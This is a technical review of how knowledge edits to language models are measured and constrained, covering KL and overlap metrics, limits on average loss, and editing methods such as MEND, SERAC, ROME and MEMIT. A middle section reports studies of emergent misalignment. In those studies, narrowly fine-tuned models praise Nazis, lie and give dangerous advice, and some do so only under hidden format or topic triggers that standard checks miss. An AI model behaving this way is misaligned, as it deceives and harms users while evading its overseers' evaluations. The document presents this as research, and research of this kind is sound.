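Lastly, these tests mark each question as right or wrong, although behaviour can change by degrees. Exact matching is too strict because it penalises a change of wording. Comparing the old and new answers is too lenient because almost anything can change as long as the old answer remains more probable than the new one.

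Wei Liu and colleagues propose dropping the reference answers and comparing the edited model with the original. They use the KL divergence between the two models' distributions for the first token after the question, which they don't present as a new idea, and a measure that is easier to interpret:

overlap_k = (number of tokens in both S_k(θ0) and S_k(θ)) / k,

where S_k(θ) is the set of the k tokens that the model with parameters θ considers most probable. If four of the original model's top five tokens are still in the edited model's top five, the overlap for k = 5 is 80%.

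### How well the measures track disturbance

To compare old and new measures, the researchers varied the weight on MEMIT's preservation term, which penalises an edit for changing a layer's output on other text. They made 2,000 CounterFact edits in a single batch at each of five weights. A lower weight lets the edits disturb the model more. The table shows the results for Llama.

| Weight on the preservation term | Exact match (%) | Old answer preferred (%) | KL divergence | Top token unchanged (%) |
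|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.3 | 89.3 | 0 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2 | 89.7 | 0.015 | 95.4 |
| 150,000 | 23.8 | 89.2 | 0.127 | 86.5 |
| 15,000 (the usual value) | 23.4 | 87.7 | 0.431 | 76.8 |
| 1,500 | 23.1 | 87.2 | 0.539 | 74.3 |
| 150 | 23.0 | 87.1 | 0.552 | 74.1 |

They compared each measure's ranking of the six models with a ranking by how much the edits had changed the layer outputs that the preservation term protects. They summarised the agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. The new measures scored a perfect 1.00 on both datasets. On CounterFact, exact matching scored 0.20 and the preference for the old answer 0.87. On ZsRE, exact matching scored 0.73 and teacher forcing 0.60.

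The paper's claim that the old measures correlate weakly with the strength of the preservation term is only partly right. The preference for the old answer puts only one of the 15 pairs of settings in the wrong order, but its range is narrow, with 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst settings.

Scores on the other old measures tended to rise as the edits disturbed the model more. The reported values of τ don't show this because they omit its sign. With a positive sign meaning that the score falls as the disturbance grows, the published scores give a τ of −0.20 for exact matching on CounterFact, and −0.73 and −0.60 for the two measures on ZsRE. On ZsRE, the unedited model had the lowest score. One possible explanation is that ZsRE edits teach the model to reply with a short answer in the same format as the references. PMET, a method related to MEMIT, raised the teacher-forcing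 score from 38.6% to 47.8% while changing the most probable next token on 87% of the questions.

The new measures scored perfectly against a yardstick that itself measures how far the edited model has moved from the original. A test of correctness needn't follow that yardstick exactly, so the result supports the new measures as measures of change but doesn't show that a model with a larger divergence is worse. The new measures also cover only the first token after the question, so they could miss a difference between two models that both begin with *The* but go on to give different answers. Wei Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

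The choice of measure affects how methods compare. On CounterFact, AlphaEdit and MEMIT score nearly the same on preference for the old answer (87.2% and 87.7%), but AlphaEdit's divergence is 0.63 and MEMIT's is 0.43. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) has since adopted the divergence and the overlap alongside the standard scores.

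### Beyond fixed lists of prompts

These tests can only find side effects on the prompts that someone chose to include. *Beyond Local Edits* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) generates test inputs by adding random noise to the embeddings of a prompt's subject, its relation or the whole prompt. Embeddings are the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. The original and edited models receive the same noisy input, and the score is the cosine similarity of their internal vectors at the last token, which is 100% if the vectors point in the same direction. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the score was 67.7% for GPT-2 XL and 83.3% for Llama 3.

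The paper concludes that conventional benchmarks may overestimate editing methods, because success rates on those benchmarks often exceed 90% while these cosine similarity scores don't. But cosine similarity and success rate measure different things, so their percentages aren't comparable. It is also unclear how the model should respond to the noisy inputs, since its output ought to change if the noise is weak enough that the input still represents the edited fact. The scores are more useful for comparing methods on the same model.

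Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, still use lists of prompts, but don't decide in advance what kind of change to look for. The original and edited models write free-form responses to the same groups of prompts. A language model reads some of these pairs of responses and describes a difference between the two models. Another language model is given this description and some new responses, and has to judge which model wrote each one. The description counts as validated if this second language model does significantly better than chance.

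They applied this procedure to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 after only ten ROME edits. Ordinary tests of the model's attitudes, based on the probabilities of *Yes* and *No*, showed almost no change. In the free-form responses, the procedure validated a difference for an average of 41 of 135 groups of prompts about personality and values, and for 37 of 50 groups of prompts about people and social groups. The edited model endorsed domination and justified harm more often. It also often started talking about Belarus, Albania and the USSR. One of the ten edits had inserted *Tirana*, the Albanian capital, as an answer.

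The procedure doesn't always find differences; on the same 135 groups, it found none in a model trained to forget Harry Potter. But its results depend on the choice of prompts, and it can miss rare failures because it compares typical responses. A validated description may also be wrong in some details, since it only has to help tell the two models apart.

### General abilities

Researchers also run edited models on general benchmarks to check for damage beyond factual knowledge. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, found that most methods preserved the abilities of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 for fewer than 20 successive edits. After 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models they tested answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

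Newer methods preserve a model's other abilities through more edits, but how many more depends on the experiment. *Beyond Memorization* (2025) inserted medical facts one after another and tested the models on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. One model's score fell from 77.9% to zero with MEMIT, but only to 76.5% after 100 edits with AlphaEdit.

Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, applied up to 1,000 CounterFact edits to the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. The table shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge where guessing scores 25%, and perplexity, the exponential of the average loss on text.

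| Model after 1,000 edits | MMLU (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.75 | 9.80 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.49 |
| LoRA, cautious settings | 62.75 | 28.96 |
| LoRA, aggressive settings | 61.00 | 39.23 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.70 |

AlphaEdit reduced the model's score almost to chance. With the same edits in two other orders, the model scored 24.5% and 51.75%, so the damage depends heavily on the order of the edits. MEMIT did little harm to this model, but brought a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model down to 24.25%. In all these runs, the edit success rate stayed at 100% and locality on neighbouring facts looked normal. This is possible because even a badly damaged model can still assign French a higher probability than English for Montesquieu.

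Anand used the published settings except when estimating the statistics about ordinary text that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit rely on. These estimates came from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000, which may have made the results worse. But other researchers have also seen AlphaEdit collapse. In *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* (2026), it was one of several methods whose scores on MMLU and a sentiment test often fell to near-random levels over 10,000 edits.

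Some recent methods do much better. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports that RLEdit, UltraEdit and its own method largely kept Llama 3's scores on five language-understanding tasks for up to 30,000 edits. But a model can change even when its benchmark scores stay stable. When Wei Liu and colleagues made 2,000 edits with RLEdit, the most probable next token stayed the same on only 2.6% of CounterFact's locality questions. They made all the edits in one batch, whereas RLEdit is meant for long sequences of edits, so this may not be a fair test.

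The cautious version of LoRA in Anand's experiment is a cleaner example, because its MMLU score was exactly the same as the unedited model's but it was worse at deciding whether to believe a document. Anand tested this with questions about unedited facts, giving the model a correct, an outdated and a misleading document for each one. The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly, the LoRA version 47.1% and the MEMIT version 45.4%. Real searches would not return such contradictory documents every time, so the drop in ordinary use is probably smaller.

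General damage doesn't seem to explain this result. Random weight changes that cut the MMLU score to 37.25% did less harm than MEMIT in a related test, which measured how well the model's confidence matched its accuracy when a document contradicted its memory. The cautious LoRA version's perplexity was a warning sign, however, because it corresponds to a 48% rise in average loss, from 2.28 to 3.37. The loosest limit that Hewitt and colleagues set allows a rise of 0.1%.

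## What does a limit on average change rule out?

Average loss revealed damage to Anand's cautious LoRA model that MMLU missed, but it can itself miss large changes on particular inputs.

### Limits on loss, outputs and weights

The ball B_ε limits how much the average loss on a general corpus can rise. De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, instead limit the change in the model's output probabilities. For each edit, they take a set O of other inputs and require

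Σ KL( p_θ0(· | x′) ‖ p_θ(· | x′) ) ≤ m, summed over every x′ in O,

where m is a small margin. A KL divergence is never negative, so a change on one input can't offset a change on another, and no single input in O can have a divergence above m. De Cao and colleagues want the probabilities to stay the same, as well as the answers, because a company may have tested its model extensively or built other software that relies on its probabilities.

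Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020), in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, began with a limit much like B_ε, under which the average loss on unmodified facts could rise by only a small constant. This was expensive to enforce during training, so they limited the movement of the weights instead:

‖θ − θ0‖ ≤ r.

Here r is the largest distance allowed. Measuring distance by the largest change in any single weight gave the most stable results.

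They justify the substitution by the continuity of the loss: if the weights move little enough, the loss also changes little. But how little is enough depends on the direction. Ikram and colleagues use a standard approximation for a model that sits at a minimum of its capability loss:

L_cap(θ) − L_cap(θ0) ≈ ½ (θ − θ0)ᵀ H (θ − θ0),

where H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Suppose the curvature is 1,000 in one direction and 0.001 in another. Moving the weights by 0.01 raises the loss by 0.05 in the sharp direction and by 0.00000005 in the flat one. A limit on distance treats the two moves as equal.

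A weight limit can still help a lot. Zhu and colleagues took a version of BERT, a 110-million-parameter model, that correctly answered 50.5% of the questions in a set of about 34,000 facts. They changed 32 of the facts and trained only the model's last block on them. Without a limit, accuracy was 82.5% on the modified facts but fell to 1.1% on the unmodified ones. With the limit, it was 77.8% on the modified facts and 43.4% on the unmodified ones. The 43.4% is still about seven percentage points below the original accuracy, which is a large loss for a change to 32 facts.

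De Cao and colleagues object that a tiny change in the weights may completely alter the output on many inputs. They compared the two kinds of limit on fact-checking and question answering. The table shows the percentage of predictions that stayed the same on other inputs, and the percentage of question-answering edits that succeeded.

| Method | Unchanged, fact-checking | Unchanged, questions | Successful edits, questions |
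|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning all layers, no limit | 87.0 | 67.6 | 100.0 |
| Zhu and colleagues' weight limit, all layers | 94.1 | 95.6 | 80.7 |
| De Cao and colleagues' editor, weight limit | 45.1 | 46.7 | 99.1 |
| De Cao and colleagues' editor, KL limit | 98.1 | 98.7 | 94.7 |

The last two rows use the same editor and support the objection. But Zhu and colleagues' weight limit preserved about 95% of the predictions, so such a limit can protect outputs if the developer chooses the distance well. The limit also caused about a fifth of the question-answering edits to fail.

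The KL limit is also weaker in practice than as written. De Cao and colleagues turned it into a training penalty, which they estimated on samples of O, so an edit can exceed m on some inputs. About 2% of the other predictions did change.

### What the ball B_ε permits

Suppose the original model has an average loss of 3 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) and ε is 0.0001. The average may then rise by 0.0003 nats. If every token gets worse by the same amount, each probability shrinks by 0.03%, which nobody would notice. But the whole rise could also fall on a few tokens:

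| Share of tokens that get worse | Rise in loss on each | A probability of 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0003 | 0.49985 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 0.025 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 300 | 3 × 10⁻¹³¹ |

If a subject accounts for only one token in 100,000 in the corpus, a model could lose essentially everything it knows about that subject and still stay within the limit on average change. The limit doesn't restrict how the model changes on kinds of text that never appear in the corpus.

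A limit on the average change allows even more harm on some tokens if the loss falls on others. Suppose the edited model's loss on ordinary web text falls by 0.01 nats on 99% of the tokens. The loss on the remaining 1% can then rise by 1.02 nats, which cuts the probabilities of those tokens by almost two-thirds. Without the gains, it could rise by only 0.03 nats.

*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves the general point for fine-tuning that should preserve a model's safe responses. Let μ be the limit on average harm, τ an unacceptable level of harm, and α a share of the prompts. If ατ is less than μ, the average can stay within the limit while harm exceeds τ on a share α of the prompts. The proof assigns harm slightly above τ to that share and no harm to the rest.

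The limit does rule out harm that is both large and common, provided that nothing improves. If no token's loss falls, at most 0.03% of the tokens can get worse by 1 nat or more, since any larger share would push the average above 0.0003. (This is an instance of Markov's inequality.)

Hewitt and colleagues rely on similar reasoning when they adjust a large model's predictions by the difference between an edited and an unedited copy of a small one. The copies have nearly the same average loss, so they expect the adjustment to make large changes "only rarely". That seems plausible for web text, but it doesn't follow from the loss limit alone, because improvements on some text could offset harm on other text. Even if large changes are rare in web text, they may be common in a chatbot's conversations.

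Their experiments include a case of concentrated harm. Some Pythia models became noticeably worse at repeating a pronoun after LoRA training, even though all of them were inside B_0.0001, which means their loss on general text had risen by at most 0.01%.

Models with similar average loss can differ widely in rare abilities. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested small language models after quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Two of the compressed models had almost the same perplexity, 24.8 and 25.0, but one could define 60.4% of a set of rare words and the other only 29.1%. Common tokens dominate the average, so losing rare words barely changes perplexity. The two were compressed from different models, which may have differed before compression, so the gap doesn't measure the damage from compression. Perplexity did clearly identify the versions too damaged to use.

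### Limiting how many examples get worse

Entesari and Fazlyab propose limiting the share of examples on which the harm is large:

(1/n) Σ 1[ Δ_i > τ ] ≤ α,

where Δ_i is the rise in loss on the i-th safe response. They set τ to 0.1 and α to 0.05, so the loss may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5% of the responses. On those 5%, it could rise by any amount.

Gradient-based training can't use this count directly, because it jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold. They therefore replace each indicator with a quantity that is never smaller, max(1 + β(Δ_i − τ), 0). With β = 10, the value in their main experiments, this simplifies to 10 × max(Δ_i, 0), and the requirement becomes

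(1/n) Σ max(Δ_i, 0) ≤ 0.005.

The method limits an average in which improvements count as zero, so they can't offset harm. This also limits how severe rare failures can be, which the original count doesn't.

In one test, they fine-tuned the four-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5 on a sentiment task, with harmful exchanges making up half of the training data. Before this training, the model gave harmful responses to 35.0% of a set of harmful prompts. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate to 54.6%, while their method kept it at 34.0% and reduced accuracy on the task by less than two percentage points. The reduction was much larger on mathematics problems, where accuracy was 26.7% with their method and 63.3% with ordinary fine-tuning. None of the seven defences they compared it with directly limits the average rise in loss, so it's unclear how much of the benefit came from the new kind of limit.

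### When a loss difference measures the distance between models

Even if gains and harms didn't cancel out, a small rise in average loss would not guarantee similar output probabilities. Suppose two continuations are equally common after some prefix in G. The original model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the edited model gives them 0.4 and 0.6. Both models have an average loss of 0.71 there, although their most probable continuations differ and the KL divergence between them is 0.081.

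If q is the distribution that the text in G comes from, then

rise in average loss = KL(q ‖ p_θ) − KL(q ‖ p_θ0).

The right-hand side compares how far each model is from the corpus. Two models can be equally far from the corpus and still be far from each other, unless the corpus was sampled from the original model. In that case, q equals p_θ0, the last term is zero, and the rise in average loss is exactly the KL divergence from the original model to the edited one.

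In that case, Pinsker's inequality converts the limit on loss into a limit on probabilities. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

total variation ≤ √(KL / 2).

For a divergence of 0.0003 nats per token, the bound is √0.00015, or about 0.012. So the edit moves at most about 1.2 percentage points of probability from some next tokens to others, averaged over contexts.

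This is much more informative than a bound on the loss, but it is still about an average. Suppose the original model gives a token a probability of almost 1 and the edited model gives it only 0.1. The divergence in that context is about log 10, or 2.3, so the limit allows this to happen in about one context in 7,700.

Small changes can also add up over a long answer. If the edited model gives an offensive word a probability of 0.0003 at every step, and the original almost never used it, the divergence is 0.0003 per token, just within the limit. But the word has about a 14% chance of appearing at least once in 500 tokens.

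The same change would produce a much larger divergence if the edited model came first, as it does in the training penalty that Hewitt and colleagues use. If the original model gave the word a probability of one in a billion, the divergence would be about 0.0035, almost 12 times the limit.

The 0.012 bound doesn't apply to the balls in their experiments, which measure the loss on OpenWebText. The Pythia models were trained on a different collection, the Pile, and even a model's own training text is not a sample from the model. To use the bound, a developer could have the original model generate the corpus, as Marek and colleagues did for their penalty against forgetting. Another option is a KL limit like that of De Cao and colleagues, which weights each continuation by the original model's probability, so only the prefixes have to come from data. Question answering has too many possible answers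 to include them all, so De Cao and colleagues used the most likely ones that a search could find.

### How much text the check requires

On a fixed corpus, a developer can calculate both losses and check whether the model is inside the ball. The developer needs a large sample to conclude that the limit also holds for similar text outside the corpus, because the permitted rise is so small.

The best approach is to run both models on the same tokens and average the differences in loss. Suppose these differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.05. To estimate a rise of 0.0003 well, the developer might want a standard error of 0.00001. The number of tokens needed is

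(0.05 / 0.00001)² = 25 million.

With ε = 0.00001, the permitted rise is 0.00003, and measuring it with the same relative precision takes 2.5 billion tokens. Testing the two models on separate samples would take far more. If the loss on individual tokens has a standard deviation of 3, each model would need about 180 billion tokens to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.00001.

These figures are optimistic. Neighbouring tokens come from the same sentence, so their differences aren't independent. A standard deviation of 0.05 also assumes there are no extreme changes. If the loss rises by 300 nats on one token in a million, the standard deviation is at least 0.3, and the developer needs at least 900 million tokens. If the harm affects only one token in 100 million, a sample of 25 million has a 78% chance of containing no harmed tokens, in which case the measured differences would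 be misleadingly small.

### Emergent misalignment as a test case

Emergent misalignment is a real case of a harmful edit, in which training on narrow examples changed a model's behaviour broadly. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original finding, which Betley and other researchers published in 2025. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests. In conversations unrelated to code, the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Misaligned models from that work scored 47.4% on TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, which was lower than the original model's score.

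Other training data can have the same effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The update doesn't need many parameters either. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect with a single rank-one LoRA adapter, and also in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters.

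A limit on weight movement might make the problem worse. In a 2026 follow-up, Soligo and colleagues found that a model needs a smaller weight change to become misaligned in general than to become misaligned only on the training topic, so the limit could exclude the narrow solution and still allow the broad one. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) cites this result to explain why narrow training has broad effects.

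The same follow-up found that a KL penalty suppresses the broad misalignment, but that the misalignment returns after very little further training without the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on four sets of subtly harmful answers, with and without a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model. They used a language model to judge the fine-tuned models' answers to general questions and to new questions on the training topic. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

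| Training topic | General questions, no penalty → penalty | Training topic, no penalty → penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.01 → 0.38 | 51.60 → 25.69 |
| Legal advice | 25.29 → 2.21 | 22.73 → 8.73 |
| Medical advice | 19.75 → 1.58 | 51.73 → 35.77 |
| Security advice | 26.25 → 2.04 | 16.83 → 6.57 |

On general questions, the penalty removed at least 90% of the misalignment in every case, though the rates remained well above the original model's 0.08%. It also removed 31% to 62% of the behaviour the training was meant to teach. That behaviour was harmful in this experiment, but a developer teaching a narrow and useful behaviour would face the same loss.

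The penalty probably weakened the intended behaviour because Kaczér and colleagues computed the divergence on the training examples, where the model is supposed to change. In another test, they swapped the meanings of arithmetic operators such as + and ×. Models trained without the penalty solved 30% to 38% of these problems, while those trained with it solved at most 1%. The penalty did no such harm on questions in Faroese, where the score rose from 41.6% to 44.6%.

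These results don't show that a small divergence guarantees safe behaviour. The penalty discourages change without setting a maximum, and the scores in the table come from single training runs. The results also don't establish whether the misaligned models would lie inside a ball such as B_0.0001, which only a measurement could settle. The models could lie inside it, because conversations with an assistant may be a tiny part of a web corpus and so contribute little to the average. But the same weight changes may also raise the loss on ordinary text enough to push them outside the ball.

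### Where to measure the change

A divergence seems more useful when measured on inputs where harm would matter. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to prevent emergent misalignment and similar problems using limited data on good behaviour. A simple KL penalty on those data did better than more sophisticated methods, and just adding the data to the training mix wasn't enough. They still found a consistent trade-off between the new capabilities and alignment.

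*DataShield* (2026) examined models fine-tuned on harmless instructions, some of which still weakened the model's safety training. It measured each model's KL divergence from the original model on a set of harmful requests. The divergence stayed very small for models whose training data posed little risk to safety. This is encouraging but somewhat expected, since a model that keeps nearly the same probabilities on harmful requests will respond to them in nearly the same way. The result doesn't show that a small divergence on ordinary text would have predicted safety on the harmful requests.

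There is good evidence that safe behaviour on one set of prompts doesn't guarantee safe behaviour on another. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of the insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string, which resembles the training data. With this instruction, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned when only 20% of the training data was insecure code.

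The trigger can be a topic as well as a format. GPT-4o was also trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its TruthfulQA score matched the original model's.

Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty or a limit on average loss, but the misalignment they found would barely change an average over typical use. If one request in 10,000 used the Python format, a misalignment rate of 22.3% on those requests would raise the overall rate by about 0.002 percentage points.

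The exact rates deserve some caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that emergent misalignment is sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but the paper traced most of this effect to differences in response length. Once the lengths were matched, further training could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Kaczér and colleagues also found that changing the judge could shift the scores, although the ranking of the methods stayed the same.

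Developers may be able to choose the test inputs before making an edit. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on a narrow dataset and found no strong examples of a model that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere. However, they could use the model's internal activity on the evaluation prompts before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If this also works for ordinary edits, a developer could use it to find the prompts most at risk and set a KL limit on those.

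## How do editing methods limit unintended change?

After choosing a limit on change, a developer has to find an edit that stays within it. Ikram and colleagues formulate this as minimising the loss on the edits while keeping the distance d between the old and new capability losses within ε. Many editing methods, including several older than this formula, in effect solve the problem approximately.

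Checking the constraint exactly requires running the model on the whole capability set after every training step. This takes a lot of compute because the capability set is usually far larger than the edit set. Each method therefore replaces the constraint with an approximation that takes less compute, and how well the edit avoids unintended change depends on how accurate that approximation is.

### Penalties on the model's outputs

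One option is to move the constraint into the training objective. Hewitt and colleagues minimise

(average of L over T) + λ × (average of KL( p_θ ‖ p_θ0 ) over other text).

The coefficient λ sets how strongly training penalises changes in the model's predictions on other text, relative to how strongly it rewards progress on the edits. Each training step needs only a small sample of that text. The KL penalty worked better than elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to each parameter according to its estimated importance.

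A penalty doesn't guarantee that a model stays within a limit ε, because nobody knows in advance which penalty weight λ corresponds to that limit. Hewitt and colleagues still have to check after each pass that the model is inside the ball, and the penalty only helps it learn more before it reaches the edge. Whether a model stayed inside depended heavily on settings such as the learning rate, so they tried ten random combinations of settings for each task, model and method. Ikram and colleagues avoid penalties partly because they require this tuning.

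A penalty can also apply to the edit prompt itself, where the model's output is supposed to change. *KLOD* allows for this by comparing the original and edited models' probabilities for every token except the target. Suppose only three tokens can follow an edit prompt, and the original model gives the target a probability of 0.1 and the other two 0.6 and 0.3. Two edits both raise the target to 0.85. The first lowers the other tokens to 0.10 and 0.05, which keeps their two-to-one ratio, while the second lowers them to 0.05 and 0.10, which reverses it. The loss in ordinary fine-tuning is the same for both edits because it depends only on the target's probability. The KL divergence over all three tokens is 1.40 even for the first edit, so penalising it would work against any successful edit.

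KLOD removes the target and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. For the original model, these become 2/3 and 1/3. The first edit keeps this ratio, so its divergence from the original is zero. The second edit reverses the ratio and has a divergence of 0.23.

KLOD also stops raising the target's probability once it is high enough. Its edit loss for each target token is

max( 0, logit(α) − logit(p) ), where logit(p) = log( p / (1 − p) ),

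p is the target's probability and α is 0.85 in the main experiments. The loss is 3.93 at a probability of 0.1 and zero at 0.85 or above, whereas the negative log-likelihood keeps rewarding increases all the way to 1. This is closer in spirit to the success threshold δ, which gives no credit for extra probability. A third term keeps the model's predictions stable at the other positions in the edit text.

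This objective uses only the text of the edits, so KLOD needs no capability set. It assumes that an edit with few side effects around its own prompt will also have few elsewhere. The evidence for this is encouraging but limited. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3, KLOD's locality score was 44.8%, compared with 1.9% for LocFT-BF, a similar fine-tuning method without these terms. KLOD's edits still disturbed more than half of what the test measures, and they carried over to paraphrases less often than LocFT-BF's, at 47.4% against 55.8%. On Qwen 2.5, KLOD did better than LocFT-BF on both locality and paraphrases.

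### A network that learns to edit

Fine-tuning on an edit starts by computing a gradient, which gives the direction to move each weight to lower the loss. MEND, by Mitchell and colleagues, trains a separate network to turn this gradient into an update with fewer side effects.

A weight matrix with 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 100 million entries. Even a simple linear map from its gradient to a rank-one update would need two trillion parameters. MEND avoids this because the gradient for a single token is the product δuᵀ of two vectors. Here u is the input that reached the layer and δ is the gradient with respect to the layer's output. (This δ has nothing to do with the success threshold.) The editing network takes these 20,000 numbers and returns two altered vectors, δ′ and u′. The update is then

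W → W − η δ′u′ᵀ,

with a learned step size η. If the edit has several tokens, MEND alters each pair of vectors separately and adds up the results. The network initially returns its inputs unchanged, so before training the update has the same direction as ordinary fine-tuning.

Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw an edit, a rephrasing of it with the right answer, and an unrelated input.
2. Compute the gradient for the edit, pass it through the editing network, and apply the resulting update to a copy of the original model.
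3. Add up the loss on the rephrasing, multiplied by a constant, and the KL divergence from the original model on the unrelated input.
4. Adjust the editing network to lower this sum.

The editing network learns to make edits that generalise because its training loss uses the rephrasing, whereas fine-tuning on one sentence does not train for generalisation. After training, a new edit takes only one gradient and one pass through the editing network.

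MEND doesn't measure the effect of a new edit on other inputs, so it relies on new edits and unrelated inputs resembling those from training. Training also starts from the original weights, so from the second edit in a sequence onwards, MEND's editing network is changing a model it wasn't trained to edit. This may help explain why MEND performs badly after many edits. In Ikram and colleagues' test with 3,000 edits, its success rate was 0.0%.

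### An external memory

SERAC, also by Mitchell and colleagues, leaves the original model unchanged. It stores each edit descriptor as text and adds two small networks, a scope classifier and a counterfactual model. For each input, the scope classifier estimates the probability that the input falls within the scope of each stored edit. If the highest probability is below 0.5, the original model produces the output. Otherwise, the counterfactual model produces it from the input and the edit with the highest probability.

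If the memory contains the edit *Who is the UK PM? Boris Johnson*, a question about where Johnson is prime minister should go to the counterfactual model, and a question about Messi's team should go to the original model.

The classifier has two versions, and the one that needs less compute converts the input and the edit into vectors and uses minus the squared distance between them as the log-probability that the edit applies to the input. A probability of 0.5 corresponds to a squared distance of log 2, so an edit applies to every input within a distance of about 0.83. Mitchell and colleagues train the classifier on pairs of edits and inputs, labelled as in scope or out of scope. They train the counterfactual model separately, on in-scope inputs with their correct outputs.

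The output stays exactly the same as before the edit for any input classified as out of scope. No other method here guarantees this for a whole class of unseen inputs, but the protection depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier wrongly classifies one unrelated question in 1,000 as in scope, a separate, smaller model answers it, and the answer could be arbitrarily bad. A limit on average change can miss this kind of rare but severe harm.

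SERAC retrieves only one edit for each input. This reduces interference between edits, but SERAC would presumably fail on a question whose answer depends on two of them. It doesn't need access to the original model's weights, so a developer can reuse the same trained editor with several models.

### Rewriting a matrix by least squares

ROME and MEMIT calculate their weight changes with a formula based on a hypothesis about where language models store facts. Each layer of a Transformer language model contains a small network, called an MLP, that processes each token separately. ROME treats the MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory in which the input vector, the key k, encodes a subject and the output vector, the value Wk, encodes properties of that subject.

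Meng and colleagues supported this hypothesis with causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as *The Space Needle is in downtown* and added noise to the subject's embeddings, which lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Then they restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring the layer 15 vector at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. MLPs in the middle layers accounted for most of the effect at that token, so ROME edits one of them.

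An edit with ROME has three steps. The first finds the key k\*, which is the input to W at the subject's last token, averaged over short random texts placed before the subject. The second uses gradient descent to find the value v\*, an MLP output that would make the model give the new answer. A KL term keeps the model's continuation of "*subject* is a" close to the original, to preserve the model's information about what kind of thing the subject is.

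The third step finds a change Δ to the matrix such that (W + Δ)k\* = v\*, while disturbing the existing memories as little as possible. Let the columns of K be the stored keys and the columns of V their values. ROME assumes that pretraining has already made W the best least-squares fit, meaning that it minimises the total squared error ‖WK − V‖². At that minimum, (WK − V)Kᵀ = 0, and this makes the cross term vanish when the square is expanded:

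‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² = ‖WK − V‖² + ‖ΔK‖².

Only the last term depends on Δ, so the problem is to

minimise ‖ΔK‖², subject to Δk\* = r, where r = v\* − Wk\*.

Write C for KKᵀ. The method of Lagrange multipliers gives ΔC = Λk\*ᵀ for some vector Λ, so Δ = Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ. The constraint then determines Λ, and the result is

Δ = r (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

Nobody has a list of the keys that a model stored during pretraining, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from Wikipedia text.

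ROME swaps the objective and the constraint of the original problem. It minimises the disturbance subject to the edit succeeding, so the disturbance has no upper limit.

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the approach to thousands of edits at once. Their method, MEMIT, collects the new keys in a matrix K₁ and the required changes in value in a matrix R. It doesn't insist on making every change exactly, and instead minimises

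‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ × (average of ‖Δk‖² over ordinary text).

Setting the derivative to zero gives (ΔK₁ − R)K₁ᵀ + λΔC = 0, where C is now the average of kkᵀ. Rearranging gives the update:

Δ = RK₁ᵀ ( λC + K₁K₁ᵀ )⁻¹.

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It first calculates what the hidden vector should be after the last of these layers. It then edits the layers in order, so that the first supplies a sixth of the change needed, the second a fifth of what remains, and so on. It recalculates the vectors after each step.

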